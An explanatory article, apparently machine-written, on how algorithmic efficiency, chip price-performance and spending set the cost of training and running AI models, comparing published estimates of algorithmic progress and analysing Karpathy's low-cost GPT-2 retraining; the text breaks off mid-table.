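# Fast algorithms, slower chips: how uneven progress shapes the cost of training and running AI

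## How algorithms, chips and spending set the cost of AI

Systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one token at a time. A token is about three quarters of an English word. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it predicts a vast body of text well. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference. Companies that sell access to models usually charge by the token.

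Training and inference both consist of arithmetic on specialised chips, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia. One addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. A model's compute is the total number of FLOP used to train or run it. Compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

For decades, chips improved largely because manufacturers fitted more transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, onto each one. In 1965, Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at a steady pace, which he revised in 1975 to about every two years. This observation, called Moore's law, usually refers to the number of transistors, not price or speed.

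### Compute needed, divided by compute per dollar

The cost of reaching a given level of AI capability comes down to one division:

cost of a capability = compute needed ÷ compute bought per dollar

Better algorithms and training data reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given level of performance, while faster or cheaper chips increase the number of operations a dollar buys. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the same relation in two steps. The price-performance of hardware determines how many operations a budget buys, and the efficiency of the algorithms determines how much performance those operations produce. When either improves, a developer can get the same performance for less money, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, or a better model for the same money, the performance effect.

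Pilz and colleagues give the example of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to test image recognition. Training a program to classify the pictures with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of roughly 200-fold. They also cite estimates that the compute needed for this task halved every nine months and that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years. Over four years, those rates imply about 40 times less compute and 4 times as much compute per dollar, so a 160-fold fall in cost. The estimates are too rough to expect so close a match, but they suggest that most of the saving came from better algorithms, which halved the cost a little more than five times, while better chips halved it twice.

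Buyers pay for a chip's speed, so the amount of compute they get per dollar also depends on how long they run the chip and how much of its speed they use. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second. This unit is operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number, so for 16-bit numbers the dollar buys nearly 90 billion operations per second. If the buyer runs the chip for four years at a third of its rated speed, the dollar yields somewhat under 4 × 10^18 FLOP. Electricity, buildings, networking and staff cost extra. Compute per dollar grows at the same rate as speed per dollar only if these extra costs, the chip's working life and the share of its rated speed in use all hold steady.

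### Fixed-capability cost and frontier cost

People who disagree about whether AI is getting cheaper are often talking about different costs. Fixed-capability cost is the cost, tracked over time, of training a model to a set level of performance or using one at that level. Frontier cost is the cost of training or using the most capable models at a given time.

The cost of training a model to a fixed capability would fall by a factor of about 4.5 each year if algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 3 a year and chip price-performance grew 1.49× a year. The first rate is a round figure in line with studies of language models up to 2023, and the second is Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips since 2023. The two rates multiply because, after a year, training would need a third of the FLOP and each dollar would buy 1.49 times as many. A result that initially cost $100 million would cost about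 $22 million after one year, $5 million after two and $1.1 million after three.

But developers keep pursuing greater capability. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If chips improve at the same 1.49× a year, the cost of a training run grows by 5 ÷ 1.49, or about 3.4× a year. The $100 million run would be followed by runs costing about $340 million, $1.1 billion and $3.8 billion over the next three years. Epoch AI's figure for the growth of training costs is 3.5× a year. The two figures are close partly by luck, since the compute trend starts in 2020 and the chip trend in 2023, and a training budget pays for more than chips.

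The frontier calculation does not include the factor of 3 from algorithms because developers use that gain to build more capable models rather than to cut costs. Five times the compute, used with methods that need a third as much, can do work that would have taken 15 times the compute with the old methods. Researchers call this larger quantity effective compute.

Pilz and colleagues point out that cheaper training does not by itself let small developers catch up, because the largest investor benefits from the same improvements and usually raises its spending faster as well. They make an exception for tasks where performance has a ceiling. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s, so spending more on that task brings little gain.

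Inference costs divide in the same way. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has fallen about 5× to 10× a year. Yet much of the progress on advanced tests has required more expensive models. Prices also include the seller's margin, so competition can lower them without any technical change. A company's total bill is different from these prices because it covers every training run, every experiment and every answer to a customer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

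The factor of 3 is the least certain rate in the example. An Epoch AI newsletter post offers a guess of around 10× a year when all stages of training are included, with a range of 2× to 50× and a warning against confidence in any single number. With chips improving at 1.49× a year, a fixed capability would become 3 times cheaper each year at a rate of 2× and 15 times cheaper at 10×, so the cost is clearly falling, but how fast is uncertain.

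Some of this uncertainty comes from how algorithmic progress is defined, so better data would not remove it. The blog post *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* points out that the answer depends on which test sets the standard, and that the halving time for required compute can differ by about a factor of ten between two performance thresholds on the same test. The answer also depends on whether one measures how much less compute today's methods need to match an old result, or how much more compute the old methods would need to match today's result, which is the compute-equivalent gain. These two numbers can differ because some methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. Multiplying the yearly rates together, as the example does, assumes that the gains are the same at every scale.

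### Yearly factors, doubling times and orders of magnitude

Some authors give growth as a yearly factor, others as a doubling time, and others in orders of magnitude (powers of ten). A yearly factor of g means a doubling time of log 2 ÷ log g years, or growth of log₁₀ g orders of magnitude per year. A doubling time of m months means a yearly factor of 2^(12/m).

| Quantity | Yearly factor | Time to double or halve | Orders of magnitude per year |
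|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance of AI chips (rising) | 1.49× | 21 months | 0.17 |
| Compute needed for a fixed capability, assumed (falling) | 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 |
| Cost of frontier training (rising) | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
| Fixed-capability cost in the example (falling) | 4.5× | 5.5 months | 0.65 |
| Compute for frontier training (rising) | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |

Orders of magnitude are convenient because they can be added instead of multiplied like factors. The 0.48 from algorithms and 0.17 from chips add up to the 0.65 for a fixed capability. Percentages can make very different rates of progress look alike. For example, a 4.5× fall in cost is a 78 percent drop, and a 10× fall is a 90 percent drop.

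Converting between annual growth rates and doubling times is also a quick way to check a claim. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* says that energy efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year and also that it doubles about every 2.7 years. But at 40 percent a year it would double in 2.1 years, and doubling every 2.7 years is growth of only 29 percent a year. The same page says that Nvidia's B200 chip, from 2024, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, from 2020, which is growth of 32 percent a year and closer to the slower figure.

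### Measuring capability

Showing that a capability has become cheaper requires a way to tell whether two models are equally capable. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Any single benchmark can distinguish between models only for a short period, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near 100 percent.

The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by joining 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index. The method comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts the score as

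expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The slope sets how sharply scores rise around that point. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, have the same difficulty, 145.4. A model at 140 on the index should score 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. A model at 150 should score 59 percent on WeirdML and 72 percent on ARC-AGI. A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores together. The fit does not use release dates or training compute, so any steady rise in capability over time comes from the scores themselves.

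Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The March 2023 version of GPT-4 scores 126, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores 162. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem in text before they answer. Among models without this step, the best score rose by 6 points a year.

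The gain of 14 points a year can't be compared with the 49 percent a year for chips, because only differences between scores are meaningful. A percentage gain would depend on the numbers Epoch AI chose for its two reference models. Starting from 150, a gain of 14 points is 9 percent, but if Epoch AI had set the two models at 30 and 50, the same progress would be 28 percent.

There is a deeper mismatch too. Ho and colleagues found that capability rises roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute:

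C = k × ln(F) + b

Here F is the training compute in FLOP, k is the capability that extra compute brings, and b represents the quality of the methods and data. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points, whether from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. Converting between a gain in points and a multiple of compute requires a value for k.

Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained each family at several sizes with the same recipe. The average k was 0.168 on the paper's original scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 apart. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell about 6× a year. Growth of 5× a year in training compute adds another 0.168 × ln(5), or 0.27, to capability each year. By this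 accounting, bigger training runs and better methods have contributed about equally to the yearly rise in capability.

The main weakness is the uncertainty in k, which is used to convert points into FLOP. The Llama 2 family alone implies a 4× yearly fall in compute, while the Llama 3.1 family implies 20×. Across all three families, the plausible range is 1× to 50×. This uncertainty has little effect on how models rank but a large effect on the conversion to FLOP.

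The index also misses whatever its benchmarks miss, and developers can tune a model to do well on well-known tests. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index. "The same capability for less" therefore means that the same test performance costs less.

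### What has slowed, and relative to what

Semiconductor progress takes several forms, which the familiar contrast between fast algorithms and slowing chips doesn't distinguish. Moore's law, strictly speaking, is about the number of transistors that fit on a chip. The usual argument for a slowdown is about the cost of each transistor. New manufacturing processes still pack transistors more tightly, but the factories and the finished silicon have become much more expensive. Performance per watt also depends on the design of the whole chip, and price-performance depends on both that design and what the seller charges.

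Improvement in the price-performance of AI chips has not obviously slowed. Pilz and colleagues cite a doubling every two years from 2006 to 2021, which equals 41 percent a year. Epoch AI found a slightly higher rate of 49 percent a year for 2023 to 2025, though the two estimates measure performance differently and the recent gains came almost entirely after mid-2024. One source of improvement may be running out. Chips do arithmetic faster on shorter numbers, and AI developers have gone from 32 bits per number to 8 or even 4, which Epoch AI thinks leaves little or no room to go further.

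Chips could be improving more slowly than they used to, or more slowly than algorithms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Even without a slowdown, chips improving at 1.49× a year would need about two years and nine months to make the threefold gain that the example assumes algorithms make in one year.

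## Language models from 2012 to 2023: how much less compute the same quality needed

The estimate that better algorithms cut compute needs threefold each year comes mostly from one study. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that between 2012 and 2023 the compute needed to predict text at a given quality halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. This estimate is still widely used. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists it as the rate for training language models. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies a 3× gain from algorithms by 1.5× from better hardware and 2.5× from larger investment, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute each year.

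Multiplying the factors this way is valid only if algorithms help equally at every scale. If some help only in large training runs, the factors would slow down together.

### What the published record shows

Ho and colleagues studied pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. They gathered results for over 400 models from around 200 papers and evaluated 25 models themselves. The analysis needed each model's size, amount of training text, publication date, and score on text from either Wikipedia or Penn Treebank, a collection of mostly newspaper articles. They had all of this for 231 models.

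The score is the model's loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token in the test. A lower loss is better. A loss of 3 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 1 in 20.

Loss falls in a regular way as models and training sets grow. Hoffmann and colleagues, at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, described the pattern in 2022 with a formula known as a scaling law. Ho and colleagues added the passage of time to it:

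L = E + (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A and B set the size of the errors that come from a finite model and a finite amount of text, and the exponents α and β set how quickly those errors shrink as N and D grow. The added factors, which begin with e, contain the publication date Y, a reference year Y₀, and the rates a and b at which better methods shrink each error.

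A year of progress therefore lowers the loss as much as multiplying the model's size by e^(a/α) and its training text by e^(b/β). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so compute is roughly 6 × N × D, and the gain in effective compute is the product of these two factors. For example, if better methods doubled the effective size every 24 months and the effective text every 12 months, effective compute would double every 8 months.

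The fitted formula gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar range of 2 to 6. Ho and colleagues also tried about 90 variants of the formula and checked how well each predicted models left out of the fit. Together, the ten best variants gave a halving time of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Even 17.6 months is shorter than the 21 months AI chips take to double their price-performance, so on this evidence algorithms have improved faster than chips.

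If the compute needed for the same quality halves every 8.4 months, it falls by a factor of about 20,000 in ten years. Ho and colleagues give a factor of 22,000 for 2014 to 2023, though later papers often attach that number to 2012 to 2023. Over the same period, the compute that developers used grew about a million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, growth in compute accounts for about 58 percent of the combined increase and algorithms account for the rest.

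Compute's share was even larger in a separate calculation by Ho and colleagues. They used Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds the possible causes in every order and averages the difference each one makes. Algorithms accounted for about 41 percent of the improvement between a simple network from 2012 and a better one from 2016, but only 5 percent between an early transformer from 2018 and OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Across all the comparisons, scaling contributed 60 to 95 percent.

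Nobody has observed the 22,000× saving directly. No comparison in the data shows a saving of even 10,000×, partly because nobody in 2014 trained a model large enough to make one possible. Ho and colleagues also warned that some recent inventions might bring little or no benefit in small models. Their formula could not show this because it applies the same yearly gain to models of every size.

### Retraining old and new models

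For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT trained small models with and without the main inventions of the period and compared how much compute each needed. The largest change in those years was the switch from LSTMs to transformers, two kinds of neural network.

An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token after another. At each step it updates a fixed-size summary of the text so far, keeping some information and discarding the rest. A transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, processes all the tokens of a training passage at once. A calculation called attention lets it use information from any earlier token directly, instead of relying on a summary. Nearly all of today's language models are transformers.

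Gundlach and colleagues began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to measure its contribution. In a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, tiny by current standards, they replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Most of the differences were small. A newer way of encoding each token's position reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44, and a newer activation function (the simple formula each artificial neuron applies) reduced it by a factor of 1.17. The schedule for changing the size of the training steps made less than 5 percent difference. The largest gain, 1.87×, came from moving the step that keeps the numbers inside the network within a steady range.

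The changes saved less compute together than their separate gains would predict. Multiplying the gains from four of them predicts a saving of 3.55×, but the measured saving was 1.33×. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the same calculation predicts 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine might do worse there than in the original Model T because the other parts do not suit it, so a test that swapped only the engine would exaggerate how much engines have improved.

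Other studies estimate the gains from better tokenizers, better data and mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token. Including these gains brings the total to about 76×, still far below 22,000×.

### One invention that looks like many

Gundlach and colleagues found the missing gains when they trained models of different sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach a loss of 4.4. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with the size of the training run.

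Loss fell at nearly the same rate for the modern transformer and a version with 2017-style components, so the later refinements reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at every size tested.

The fitted lines for the LSTM and the 2017-style transformer show how a single invention can produce what looks like steady yearly progress. C is the training compute in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss of a perfect predictor:

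LSTM: L − 1.9 = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: L − 1.9 = 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

Setting the two equal shows that an LSTM would need about 62 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10^18 FLOP. If developers then increase their compute 4.1× a year, the historical trend for notable AI models, the factor rises to 99 after one year and 158 after two. With no new inventions after the transformer, algorithms would seem to improve by 59 percent a year when measured against the LSTM and not at all when measured against the transformer.

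Gundlach and colleagues obtain 63 percent a year from the same kind of comparison with a modern transformer. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the reader knows which old method it starts from. Even a steady rate measured against LSTMs does not guarantee any improvement over current models.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

A developer with more compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or both. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of the extra compute for a larger model. Under their rule, ten times the compute calls for a model about 5.4 times larger and a training text only 1.9 times longer. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that the two should grow about equally, by roughly 3.2 times each, and showed the benefit with a model named Chinchilla. Later researchers traced the error in the Kaplan rule to the small models used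 to derive it, to parameters Kaplan and colleagues had not counted, and to the way the training runs started.

This correction is an unusual algorithmic gain because it needs no new architecture. The gain also grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its size from the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules instead of measuring it. Their formula gives almost no gain at 10^19 FLOP, 3.7× at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (their figure for notable models in 2023), and about 7× at 10^23 FLOP. The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022 and the Chinchilla rule afterwards, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule the developer followed.

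Extending the results to the compute of 2023 gives a total gain of 3,360× over the LSTM:

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total, on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Later refinements and mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |

The two changes that depend on scale make up 88 percent of the gain. A gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023 averages 2.1× a year, somewhat slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate. Better data, better tokenizers and many small inventions could explain some of the remaining 6.5× gap.

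Gundlach and colleagues estimate an algorithmic gain of only about 20× for a developer who stayed at 10^16 FLOP throughout, whereas Moore's law gives 32× in ten years. Chips may therefore have improved faster than algorithms at that scale, so the contrast between fast algorithms and slow chips applies mainly to developers who kept increasing their compute.

### How far the small experiments reach

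The final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips, which date from 2017. The largest runs used roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the lines must be extended by a factor of about 100,000 to reach the compute of 2023. Over that range, small errors in slope cause large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues made the difference between the two slopes 25 percent smaller or larger, while keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. Their abstract on the website of ICML 2026, the machine-learning conference that accepted the work, still lists 6,930×, about twice the latest figure.

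The yearly rate varies less than the total. Over eleven years, a total gain of 485× is 1.8× a year, and 35,860× is 2.6× a year. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule accounted for most of the gain in all of these tests, so the finding that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is better supported than the figure of 3,360×.

The slopes could be wrong for other reasons. Researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers well, while few have studied how to scale up LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. On the other hand, the models were trained on passages of only 128 tokens, which give an LSTM less to remember, so longer passages might favour the transformer more.

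The estimated share that depends on scale may also be too low. Gundlach and colleagues counted mixture of experts as a fixed 2× gain, but Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that found a gain of 7× at 10^22 FLOP and another that found 20× at 10^20 FLOP. In both studies, the gain rose with compute. The results differ too much to establish its size.

The experiments also leave out two probable sources of progress. Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the training data, whose quality may account for much of the gain, or cover post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason through problems. Early reasoning models brought an improvement equivalent to about ten times more pretraining compute, though they also use more compute for each answer.

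### Whether the record overstates progress

The historical estimate has a problem that more data of the same kind would not fix. Ho and colleagues assumed that everyone who trained a model in a given year had equally good methods. Whitfill (2025) points out in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that this is unlikely, and that a developer's methods probably influence how much compute and data it chooses to use.

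Suppose a company with excellent methods can build the leading model from a modest amount of text, while a weaker rival needs far more to keep up. Extra text would then seem to help little in the published record, because the companies using the most text have the worst methods. The fitted exponent β would therefore be too small, and since yearly progress in using data equals b ÷ β, the estimate of that progress would be too high.

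Controlled experiments, which vary the amount of text but keep the method fixed, gave a β of about 0.37, compared with about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that the fit overstates the growth rate ninefold. If the same correction applied to the whole estimate, the halving time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and algorithms would have improved much more slowly than chips.

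A correction this large is hard to believe. Whitfill calls the argument a first pass and notes that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute their low exponent to the scale of the models in their data. Their preferred formula also leaves out E, the loss of a perfect predictor, and this omission alone tends to make the fitted exponents smaller.

The fit could also underestimate algorithmic progress. If the companies with the best methods also have the most data, it attributes some of the gains from algorithms to data. In Whitfill's simulations with a true growth rate of 45 percent a year, a moderate link of this kind lowered the estimate to 16.5 percent, while an equally strong link in the opposite direction raised it to 93 percent.

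Later evidence supports the premise, though not the ninefold correction. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. After allowing for compute and release date, they estimate that Microsoft used compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers. Efficiency also varied widely among models from the same company. Because these differences are so large, a model's publication year is a poor measure of how good its developer's methods were.

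### Estimates for newer models

Mertens and colleagues did allow for differences between companies, and their result for shared progress is close to the old estimate. Matching the late-2024 level on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects, would have taken 7.5 times as much compute with the methods of early 2023. The midpoints of the two periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5× a year. Whitfill and two co-authors also estimated 3× a year, with an interval of 2× to 40×.

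Patel and Han (2026) avoided the selection problem in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* by training models from scratch with combinations of publicly known training recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. In training runs of up to 10^19 FLOP, recipes and data together cut the compute needed for the same quality by only 1.57× a year. Patel and Han give several reasons why this is below Ho and colleagues' 3×, including that some gains may appear only in larger models or with longer passages. Their test also consisted of fairly easy questions, and different improvements might have mattered on other tests.

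Estimates based on the capabilities of finished models are higher. The 2025 paper by Ho and colleagues gives 6× a year from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For the models with the most efficient methods, rather than the highest scores, it gives about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×. These figures assume that the gains do not depend on scale, because the researchers had too little data to test this.

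The highest estimates measure how quickly models that use less compute catch up with earlier ones. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, covers models from 2023 to 2025. Scher tracked the least compute any model had needed to reach each of a series of capability levels. The median fall was 16× a year, and a weighted average across levels was about 60×. Scher expected 20× for the following year, with a range of 2× to 200×.

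Such trends can rest on very few models. Scher's estimate for one capability level was a fall of 30,000× a year. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example. OpenAI's GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the compute needed would fall 244-million-fold in a year.

Catching up can also be easier than leading because developers can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Estimates of the compute used this way usually leave out what went into the larger model. Distillation does save compute for someone reproducing an existing capability, but this doesn't show that the leading developer could have built the original model with as little compute.

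Anson Ho, who led the 2024 and 2025 papers, weighed most of this evidence in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026 before guessing around 10× a year. His guess is higher than the pretraining estimates because it includes post-training. One case in the newsletter implies a smaller gain of 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3, from 2020, but did far better on a broad test of knowledge.

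Ho also finds the higher rates puzzling. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a rate of 10× a year would mean a million-fold gain in efficiency. Their designs do not look different enough to explain that gain, so better data and gains that grow with scale probably account for much of it.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Experiments with recipes and data, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 1.49–1.65× |
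| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to larger models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 1.8–2.6× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | not given |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Many benchmarks combined | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all stages of training | 10× | 2–50× |
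| MIRI | Cheapest model at each level, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (forecast) |

The ranges were produced in different ways. For example, Patel and Han's reflects only the noise in their experiment, while Epoch AI's is a personal judgement. The central figures also measure different things, so averaging them would not give a better estimate. For pretraining alone, 2× to 3× a year is a reasonable estimate. Higher rates are plausible for a developer who can also use new post-training methods and learn from existing models.

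### When compute grows more slowly

If many gains depend on scale, efficiency should improve much more slowly when compute is held fixed. Forethought calculated both rates using figures from an earlier version of the MIT work; a later version has lower totals. With compute growing as it did historically, efficiency rose 21,400× from 2017 to 2025, doubling about every 7 months. With compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP, it rose 155×, doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the 155× came from the transformer, so progress after its introduction would be slower still.

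This matters for governments that might restrict AI by limiting the size of training runs. *The Closing Window* (2026) reports published estimates of algorithmic progress from 3× to 60× a year, and warns that any such limit would have to keep falling as developers learn to reach the same capability with less compute. Eventually a single consumer chip might be enough to train a dangerous model. Forethought replies that a fixed limit would remain effective for longer than these rates suggest if most gains depend on scale, because it would also stop developers from reaching the sizes at which the gains appear.

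However, the past may be a poor guide to research under such a limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that researchers may have developed algorithms for large training runs because compute was growing. If it stopped growing, they might put more effort into methods that work well in small runs, as some university laboratories already do. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, which suggests that better data can bring gains without ever larger runs.

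Some improvements would still be harder to discover. A method that helps only in large models can look useless in a small trial, and few developers will pay for a large trial of a method that failed in a small one. Mertens and colleagues expect slower growth in compute to slow progress at the frontier in any case. Compute explained 77 percent of the best model's performance at the start of the period they studied and 88 percent at the end.

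Limits on chips, electricity or spending could therefore slow both the growth of compute and the apparent improvement in algorithms. In the example of the LSTM and the transformer, compute grew 4.1× a year and algorithms seemed to improve by 59 percent a year. If compute grew only 2× a year, the apparent improvement would fall to 26 percent, and if compute stopped growing, it would fall to zero.

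## GPT-2 retrained for under $100

OpenAI released GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in 2019. In January 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, trained a model about as capable for $73. His code and results are public, and outsiders know enough about OpenAI's run to estimate how much of the saving came from chips and how much from methods.

In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, Karpathy (2026) puts the cost of training the original GPT-2 at about $43,000, for 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips running for 168 hours at $8 an hour each. His program, nanochat, ran for 3.04 hours on a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, which rents for about $24 an hour, for a total of about $73. The cost fell by a factor of 589, which Karpathy rounds to 600. Over seven years, it halved about every nine months, or fell by a factor of 2.5 a year.

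"The same ability" here means the same score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. Guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. GPT-2 scored 0.2565, and Karpathy's January model scored 0.2585.

The $43,000 figure is an estimate pieced together from a 2019 Reddit thread and a description of the model on a public website. Google charged $8 an hour for a board of four chips, so the "32 chips" were probably 32 boards. If OpenAI used 32 single chips, its run cost about $11,000 and the cost fell by closer to 150×.

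### Records after January

Karpathy keeps a public list of the fastest training runs that beat GPT-2, all done on the same type of machine. nanochat's *Leaderboard* describes the first five, and RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a sixth.

| Date in 2026 | Main change | Hours | Cost at $24 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January | First record | 3.04 | $73 |
| 2 February | 8-bit arithmetic in most of the model | 2.91 | $70 |
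| 5 February | Twice as much text in each training step | 2.76 | $66 |
| 3 March | A different collection of training text | 2.02 | $48 |
| 9 March | Changes found by an AI agent | 1.80 | $43 |
| 14 March | More changes from automated research | 1.65 | $40 |

At $40, training GPT-2 costs about 1,100 times less than it did in 2019. None of the later gains came from better chips. When Karpathy released nanochat in October 2025, it needed about 12 hours on the same type of machine to pass GPT-2, according to Simon Willison's *nanochat*. The time fell sevenfold over the next five months, but this was partly catching up, since Karpathy took most of the early improvements from an existing contest to train a smaller version of GPT-2 as fast as possible.

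Small differences between records mean little because the scores are noisy. Karpathy ran the 3 March version seven times. Three of the models scored below GPT-2, and the average score was just above GPT-2's.

### Chips, methods and data

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) suggests how the 600× might divide: 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisation (fitting the program to the machine) and 8× from better data. Byrnes got the 6× by assuming that compute per dollar grew 30 percent a year for seven years, and guessed the other three factors. He wrote the post quickly, claims no expertise in training language models and did not check the split in detail.

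The hardware factor is the easiest to test. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Hans Gundlach, 2026) compares 420 trillion FLOP/s for $8 an hour in 2019 with 1,979 trillion for $3.44 an hour in 2024, an 11× improvement in computation per dollar. An H100 reaches 1,979 trillion only with 8-bit numbers or with a shortcut that skips zeros. For ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, which Karpathy's January run used, its limit is about 989 trillion. With that limit and Karpathy's price of $3 per chip-hour, the improvement is 6.3×, very close to Byrnes's figure. Some of the improvement may reflect differences between cloud companies' prices rather than better chips.

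Learning algorithms and data both reduce the number of operations. Nanochat used 4.33 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-2's training text came to about 10.7 billion tokens, so at six operations per parameter per token, each pass through it took

6 × 1.5 billion × 10.7 billion ≈ 9.6 × 10^19 FLOP

OpenAI did not report the number of passes. Gundlach assumes 10, while Epoch AI's database uses 20. Under these assumptions, GPT-2 took 22 to 44 times as many operations as nanochat. Byrnes's factors for learning algorithms and data multiply to 40×, near the top of this range.

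The remaining factor is how fully each run used its chips. Karpathy's H100s ran at about 50 percent of their maximum 16-bit speed. OpenAI's 32 boards ran at 12 percent of theirs if GPT-2's training made 10 passes over the data, or 24 percent if it made 20.

| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Estimate from the two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 6.3× |
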